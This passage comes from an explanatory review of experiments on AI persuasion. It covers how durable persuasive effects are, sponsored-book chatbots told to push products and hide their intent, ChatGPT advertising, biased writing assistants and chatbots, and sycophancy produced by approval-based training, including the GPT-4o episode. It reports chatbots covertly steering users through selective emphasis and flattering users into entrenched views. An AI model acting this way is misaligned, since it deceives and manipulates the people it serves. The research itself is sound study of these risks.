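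All eight produced more action than the approach that had worked best on attitudes, but the differences among them were small. Information, which had been very effective at changing opinions, had no special advantage in getting people to act.

The researchers also found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most produced the most action, so an AI's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The two may still be related, because random error can easily hide a modest correlation when strategies have similar effects.

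The researchers interpret this as the AI persuading people who were unconvinced and mobilising those who were already sympathetic. Suppose one person starts at 2 on a 7-point scale of support and another starts at 7. A good argument might move the first to 4, a large change in attitude that may still not be enough for a signature. The second can't move any higher on the scale but may sign as soon as someone asks. The scale exaggerates this contrast because it can't record any strengthening of the second person's support.

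This fits the campaign evidence that sympathetic people are the easiest to move to action. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and some of the causes, such as care for disabled children, have few open opponents. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, chatbots mostly failed to make their candidates' supporters more likely to say they would vote. An increase of nearly 20 points in petition signing therefore doesn't imply a similar increase in turnout.

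### Several months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their four experiments. In the first three, 2,782 people rated the same policy positions again after a median of ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

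The follow-up was not preregistered, but people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human. About 14 per cent of the AI's original effect remained after ten months, compared with more than a third after one month in the study of 707 issues. Even a small effect after ten months is hard to explain by participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI's effect also faded no faster than the humans'. One might expect it to fade faster if the AI's long, rapid messages had worked only by leaving people too little time to think of objections.

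Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. The difference between the two groups was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence.

The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when people need to act only once. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades by the next morning, and a signature stays on a petition. But a campaign that changes someone's opinion of a candidate in March needs that opinion to last until the election.

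### Is this superhuman persuasion?

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, described AI as "very good, but likely not superhuman" on the average political issue. The contests with experts weaken that conclusion. AI now seems to be superhuman in text conversations with strangers about policy, if "superhuman" means better than the best available people at the same task.

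The experiments don't support the idea that AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything, which the word can also suggest. An average shift of about 14 points leaves many people on the same side of an issue, and most of the shift disappears within a year. The constrained AI's tie with the coached debaters also suggests that AI's advantage comes mainly from delivering more arguments, not from discovering ones that no human could think of. AI would keep that advantage in a real campaign, because no campaign would make its chatbot wait 92 seconds before each reply.

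Sceptics point out that an experiment guarantees people's attention. Felix Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is much harder. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations, probably don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default. He sees no evidence of comparable effects in real politics.

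This is a good reason to expect smaller effects outside experiments, but it doesn't explain why AI beat the human experts, who had the same attentive participants. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Paying participants for their attention could still have inflated the AI's lead, because that lead depended on people reading messages of nearly 300 words. If people skim or leave, the AI may do no better than it did under the human limits.

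Speech could also reduce the AI's lead. Saying 294 words takes roughly two minutes at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, so an AI could not deliver information nearly as fast in speech as it does in text. But humans may not gain much from speaking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

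The human experts were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or a family doctor might do better, and so might experienced negotiators or politicians. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which also prevented the experts from using prepared answers as a real campaign team might.

If rival campaigns can use the same AI, its persuasive advantage may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the company that built the AI, since it decides which positions the AI will argue for. Because the AI's lead was only 1.5 points after ten months, they also think the real-world effect of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to it.

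## Experiments on assistants that lean without being asked

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI's only task was to persuade people, and participants were there to be argued with. A real campaign would first have to find willing listeners, and Chen and colleagues' advertisements attracted very few. An assistant that people use for shopping, writing or looking things up already has their attention, and any influence is part of the answer they asked for.

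Chatbots would probably influence people's politics mostly by leaning without being asked. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines real conversations and finds that information seeking, writing and document work make up 89.5 per cent of users' requests to AI on political matters.

An assistant may lean because its owner or an advertiser deliberately steers it, for example by instructing it to favour a product. It may also produce one view more often than another because of how it learned, without anyone intending it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call the resulting influence "latent persuasion". Most of the experiments below create a strong lean on purpose, so they measure how such a lean affects users but not how far ordinary assistants lean.

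### Shopping with a chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored", without telling most participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

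Participants named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
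| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. Replacing it with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Almost all the increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Compared with search, the persuading chatbot had a persuasion rate of 0.388 / 0.776, or 50 per cent. The rate for Fox News was about 12 per cent.

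But a vote usually matters more to people than these books did. In every group, more than 60 per cent of participants later preferred a dollar to their chosen book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A shopper who is nearly indifferent between two novels and cannot check reviews should be easy to steer. The experiment did not test expensive purchases. A real advertiser, though, could match products to each shopper's tastes, which might make the persuasion more effective.

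Participants who had talked to a persuading chatbot were as likely to keep their book as those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group, and did not change significantly in the search group. Most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

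The researchers had predicted that the warning and labels would reduce persuasion, but the drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also weakened because the labelled group came from a separate study a few weeks later. Labels clearly left most of the chatbot's influence intact, but they may have reduced it. One possible reason for their limited effect is that a label marks the book as sponsored without showing that the chatbot's arguments are part of the promotion.

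The chatbot sold about a third fewer sponsored books when it hid its intent, because it praised them less and described the alternatives more fairly. It still almost doubled the share of participants who chose a sponsored book compared with search. Only 14.6 per cent reported noticing any bias, and only 22.3 per cent did when the chatbot made no attempt to hide its aim. Those who noticed usually identified the sponsored books correctly.

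The chatbots relied heavily on criticising the alternatives. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one, and they added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books far more often. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these tactics more. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so some of this link may reflect differences between the shoppers. The chatbots rarely invented facts, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct. They slanted their advice through selective emphasis, much as a partisan channel does when it chooses which stories to cover.

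### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea dystopian, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Adults on the free tier and the cheapest subscription see the advertisements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August they ran in more than 40 countries and earned revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

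The company's rules, in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), require a clear label and a visual separation between advertisement and answer. They also bar advertisements near conversations about health or politics, and promise that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes the system on the basis of interviews with OpenAI staff:

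1. A language model called the orchestrator, which runs separately from the one that writes the answers, summarises the conversation.
2. It retrieves advertisements that fit what the user seems to want, drawing on past chats if the user's settings allow this.
3. It checks whether each advertisement would be useful to the user.
4. The remaining advertisers compete in an auction, in which a more relevant advertisement can beat a higher bid.

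Someone who has mentioned a hiking trip might therefore see an offer on hiking shoes days later, while asking for help with a work email. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular groups, if more than 25,000 entries match ChatGPT accounts. The news site 404 Media found this by placing its own ads, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*. Users who turn off personalisation can still see ads that match their current conversation.

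If OpenAI's description is accurate, these advertisements are closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment than to the persuasion. They may be milder still, because they appear outside ChatGPT's own recommendations. The experiment therefore suggests that they should shift choices only slightly. But outsiders can't see the instructions and logs that would confirm that the advertisements are kept separate from the recommendations, so they largely have to trust OpenAI. In the book experiment, the neutral and persuading chatbots had the same interface and models, and differed only in their instructions.

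OpenAI faces commercial pressure to go further. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Benji Shomair, the company's head of monetisation, said advertising had never entered "as intimate an environment as ChatGPT", and that partners had asked for things the company would not do. OpenAI nevertheless plans to let businesses reach users in "more native ways". Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was showing advertisements while people waited for ChatGPT to generate an image. Users can still recognise these as advertisements, but in the book experiment, effects were much larger when the promotion was part of the advice.

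### Writing assistants

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting what they might write. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, running on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue to some of these participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad.

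Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue the assistant's side in their posts. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unassisted group. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Both shifts were larger than those from in-person deep canvassing, but the question was less divisive and the survey came minutes after participants wrote their posts.

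Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences still tended towards the view it favoured. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without using any suggestion and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant.

Few participants noticed that the assistant leaned to one side. Ten per cent of those who already agreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Most also believed that it had not affected their argument. Only about 14 per cent guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the results.

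Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, slightly more than the average effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI in the British study of 707 issues. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed.

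One group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than seeing them as suggestions. The effect therefore depends on how the arguments are presented as well as what they contain. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or the suggestions may bring one side's points to mind more easily. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted no suggestions, which counts against the first explanation unless reading the suggestions changed what they wrote.

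The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured opinions weeks beforehand. Opinions then moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not change. Telling people about the bias, either in advance or afterwards, did not reduce the shift. The experiments didn't test whether the new opinions lasted.

### Chatbots with a political bias

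In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them it might be biased. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. Four-fifths began by asking what the subject was, much as they would with a search engine.

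In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each area's share, in percentage points.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
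| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Half of these changes differed significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral chatbot: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget. Following its advice is less surprising than changing party would be, because the participants were dividing imaginary money and had no settled plan to defend.

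On the obscure subjects, people in both parties also moved towards the views of a chatbot biased towards the other side. The main exceptions were subjects that liberals usually support, where the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot itself moved people in both parties in a liberal direction, which left little room for a further shift.

In the biased groups, 54 per cent of participants said that their chatbot was probably or definitely biased. That is far more than the share who noticed anything in the bookshop experiment, but the researchers asked a direct question with two "yes" and two "no" answers, so people guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants who spotted the bias followed it about as much as those who didn't. However, the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from noticing, and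 people who notice bias may differ in other ways from people who don't.

The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot, for example, wrote about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed fairness. As in the book experiment, checking individual claims would miss most of this difference in emphasis.

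### Chatbots as a source of political information

The results are more reassuring when people use ordinary chatbots to look up political facts. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32 per cent had used them to research politics or current affairs before the vote, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. Only 9 per cent of the whole sample named chatbots as a source of political information, so 13 per cent is best treated as an upper estimate.

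The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, then ran an experiment with 1,147 other people. Participants rated true and false statements on immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19, and researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. The gap between belief in true and false statements grew by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, with an estimated difference of 0.02 points between chatbot and search users. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

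Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no outside help, and about as much as those who used Google.

This evidence makes it unlikely that the chatbots tested were badly misinforming their users, but it does not quite show that they were as good as search. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 as negligible, and their interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have produced anywhere from about a third less learning than search to about 50% more.

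In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter participants' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people learned compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This experiment measured a different outcome from the studies that found large persuasive effects. A chatbot arguing for a random side will sometimes support the truth and sometimes oppose it, so opposite effects on knowledge could have cancelled out in the average. The result gives some reassurance about knowledge, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot's owner could change people's opinions by pushing everyone in the same direction.

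The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That conclusion is fair for ordinary chatbots, though the institute notes that its findings come from one country, one election and short sessions with a few models.

### How far do ordinary assistants lean?

*IssueBench* (2025) measures lean in the kind of writing people request from chatbots. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. A typical prompt might ask for an essay on AI regulation. If a model's essays are usually critical when the request is neutral, the model has a negative bias on that issue. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models tested were closer to Democratic voters' views than to Republican voters' views. Companies have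 since replaced most of the models available in early 2025, and the newer ones may lean differently.

A measurable lean in what a model writes doesn't necessarily change what its users think. The best evidence comes from the British experiment, because its main chatbots had only their ordinary instructions. People who researched a topic with these chatbots moved slightly towards progressive views, but people who used a search engine moved by about the same amount. Any lean in the chatbots had no detectable effect beyond that of searching the web. The neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' study also moved people in a liberal direction, but the study had no search group, so nobody can tell whether the shift came from the model's lean or from learning about an unfamiliar subject.

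Users can't tell deliberate steering from an accidental lean, since both may produce the same essay. Tests like *IssueBench* can detect both, but finding the cause requires access to the company's instructions and training records. A rule requiring advertisers to disclose sponsorship would do nothing about a lean that no one intended or knows about.

The number of people who consult chatbots about politics limits how much either kind of lean could affect an election. Suppose that every chatbot British voters consulted in 2024 had favoured the same party and moved its users' voting intentions by 5 percentage points, as the pro-Carney chatbot did in Canada. If a third of the effect had lasted until polling day, with 13 per cent of voters exposed, the party would have gained about 0.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race. The estimate also assumes that an assistant answering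 questions is as persuasive as one openly arguing for a candidate. But the gain would rise in proportion to the number of users, and the owner would not have to pay to find an audience.

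## Experiments on agreeable AI and users' judgement

The biased assistants described above favoured a product, a party or one side of an argument. A chatbot can also favour its user. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is unwarranted. It can arise unintentionally from ordinary training, and it pushes different users in different directions.

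### How training on approval produces sycophancy

In post-training, developers reward replies that people like, among other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Approval can turn into sycophancy in five steps:

1. Users rate replies, for example by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of them give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.
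2. The developer turns the ratings into a reward signal, which scores new replies. The score doesn't separate approval of a correct answer from approval of a pleasant one, so agreement raises it.
3. The model writes replies to a large number of prompts, and the reward signal scores them.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
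5. After many rounds, the model agrees more readily with everyone, including people who never rated anything.

The reward model in the British persuasion experiments only chose among drafts. Here the training changes the model itself.

Developers combine several reward signals, so which reply earns the higher reward depends on how they weight them. For example, a man might ask about his plan to quit his job without savings. A candid reply might score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the candid reply gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for half, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.65.

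OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

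The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, so the clicks may not be the only cause.

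OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

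Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. But a developer that ignored user feedback would lose useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI at first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if people eventually tire of being agreed with.

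### How often chatbots take the user's side

Earlier research mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied "social sycophancy", which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the user says, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

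The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts of three kinds. They used a language model to classify the replies and calculated the share that endorsed the user's action, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of cases, and the paper reports that AI did so 49 per cent more often. The 49 appears to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed the action in nearly 90 per cent of their clear replies. With a relative increase, the rate would be only about 58 per cent.

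The second set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The third set described harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

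In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline because highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond in real social life. In an extract quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng points out that humans are also likely to be sycophantic in such settings. A friend who hears about a quarrel will probably be kinder than a stranger on Reddit.

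Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because users often treat AI as a neutral source, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They accept that nobody knows how the models would compare with people close to the user. Meng's objection therefore limits what the 49 per cent figure can show, but it has little bearing on the experiments that followed, which compared two kinds of AI reply.

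### Judging one's own conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which the community had judged the poster to be wrong. They then read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

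The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the affirming reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
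| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For real conflicts, the difference in how strongly participants felt they were in the right was equivalent to about 17 points on a 0–100 scale, and the difference in their willingness to repair the conflict was equivalent to about 8 points. These effects were at most half as large as in the first experiment. People know much more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, and effects were also smaller on familiar subjects in the campaign experiments.

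All these figures compare affirmation with disapproval, so they combine two effects, as the two-way gaps in the election experiments do. The affirming chatbot may have made people more sure of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them less sure, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people often took "neutral" replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore can't show whether someone who consults an agreeable chatbot ends up worse off than someone who consults nobody. In the real conflicts, the chatbot had only the participant's side, and some participants may have been right.

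The outcomes were mostly stated intentions, and the closest to behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. Of the letters written after a disapproving reply, 75 per cent included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent of those written after an affirming reply. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which suggests that they influenced people partly by omission, as the sponsored chatbots and partisan channels did.

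In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label did not significantly change the reply's effect on their judgement. Sycophantic replies had larger effects on people who considered the adviser objective, although the researchers did not assign that belief at random.

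If users want to return to a sycophantic AI, a company that removes sycophancy may lose them to a rival that keeps it. Aiming for long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem, at least if companies measure satisfaction by whether people come back. However, saying that one would return is weaker evidence than returning, and trials lasting weeks can test what people do.

### Entrenching a view and implanting one

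Implanting a view means giving people an opinion they did not hold, while entrenching a view means making them surer of an opinion they already held, or more extreme in it. Suppose two people rate their support for gun control at 70 and 30 out of 100. A chatbot that argues for gun control might move them to 75 and 35, raising the average by 5 points. A chatbot that agrees with each of them might move them to 75 and 25. They would then be 10 points further apart, but a study that measured only the average shift would find no effect, because the average would still be 50.

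Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether sycophantic AI entrenches users' views (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). In the first, Americans discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o: one told to validate their views, one told to question them, and one with no special instructions. A control group talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

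Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while the challenging chatbots did the opposite. The validating chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants preferred these chatbots and tended to consider them unbiased. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reported on the study before it had passed peer review.

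The third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts supporting the participant's view with chatbots that only validated it. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the evidence that factual claims account for much of AI's persuasive effect. It also suggests that a chatbot that stopped complimenting its users could still entrench their views by selecting facts that suit them.

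The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an ideally rational person can spiral into a false belief by consulting a sycophantic AI. As a simplified example, suppose a woman gives her hunch about the stock market even odds of being right. She believes that a chatbot endorses 80 per cent of true ideas and 40 per cent of false ones, so each endorsement should double her odds. If she treats five endorsements as separate pieces of evidence, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. But if the chatbot would have endorsed any idea, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be at 50 per cent.

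Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about how the chatbot behaves. The calculation shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how often it happens. It also shows that entrenchment and implantation can overlap, since a woman who goes from 50 to 97 per cent has gained a conviction she did not have before. The people in the conspiracy experiments were in a similar position, because they chose a theory they were unsure about. Entrenchment still differs from implantation in that a sycophantic chatbot builds on the user's own suggestion, so a propagandist can't use it to give millions of people the same new belief.

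Ordinary chatbots adapt to their users' politics. *AI Pandering* tested them with simulated users and found that they moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, most strongly when that view was extreme. The study measured only what the chatbots said, so it doesn't show how this affects people. By contrast, Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the data editor of the *Financial Times* argues that AI tends to move people towards mainstream and expert opinion.

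Both could be true, but for different kinds of questions. A chatbot has less room to agree with a mistaken user about an established fact than about a quarrel with a sister, because it hears only the user's account of the quarrel and cannot check it. Luettgau and colleagues' experiment also points this way, since telling GPT-4o to flatter people's views did not change what they learned about factual statements.

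### Does warmth make an AI more persuasive?

Agreeable chatbots are often also warm, and warmth could itself affect users' judgement. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by writing both the affirming and the disapproving replies in two styles, one friendly and informal, the other neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

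In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth together with tailoring. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the money and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

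Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points. Adding both weakened it by 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

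The praise and personal references may have made the assistant's persuasive intent more obvious, or the emojis may have made it seem less competent. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer but contained no more information about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant.

The evidence that warmth backfires is fairly weak. The sample was large enough to detect standardised effects of 0.20 reliably, but the estimates were only about 0.15. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The results are better evidence that a friendly tone alone does not make an unfamiliar assistant much more persuasive.

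None of the styles had a detectable effect on decisions. In every version, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the money rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it changed their minds. The study had no group without an assistant, but such a lopsided shift suggests that the arguments had considerable influence even without charm. The decision was also easy to change, because the city was imaginary and participants had nothing to lose.

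AI companions are usually both warm and personal, a combination that did about as well in the experiment as the plain version. Unlike the assistant in the experiment, though, a companion may show warmth through more than emojis, by remembering a user's troubles and responding to them over months. Someone who values that relationship might change their mind to preserve it, or might trust the companion on a subject where they would question a stranger. One short conversation about a flood barrier cannot test either possibility.

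Warmth could also increase an AI's influence without making any single conversation more persuasive. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made conversations more enjoyable, and people return to conversations they enjoy. A companion that someone consults every evening has many more chances to present one-sided facts than an assistant they consult once. Training language models to sound warmer could also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to research by Ibrahim and others cited by Yazan and colleagues.

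## Trials lasting weeks: attachment, reliance and advice

A single conversation can't show whether people grow attached to an AI or whether its appeal lasts, so several teams have run trials in which people talked to chatbots repeatedly for between five days and a month. The teams randomly varied how the chatbots behaved. These trials measure attachment and reliance well, but few test whether attached users are easier to persuade.

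### Setting the strength of an AI's warmth

The largest of these trials concern relationship-seeking AI, which shows personality and feeling and tries to bond with the user. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions made jokes, expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed interest in the user.

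Developers can set a chatbot's manner through written instructions, but users can often talk it out of them. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. The method has three steps:

1. Language models write example conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Nearly 16,000 of these pairs go into the training.
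2. Llama processes text in layers, which represent it as long lists of numbers called activations. The training software looks for a vector, v, that makes the warm replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer, and the cold replies more likely when subtracted.
3. In every conversation with a participant, the system adds a fixed multiple of the vector:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × v

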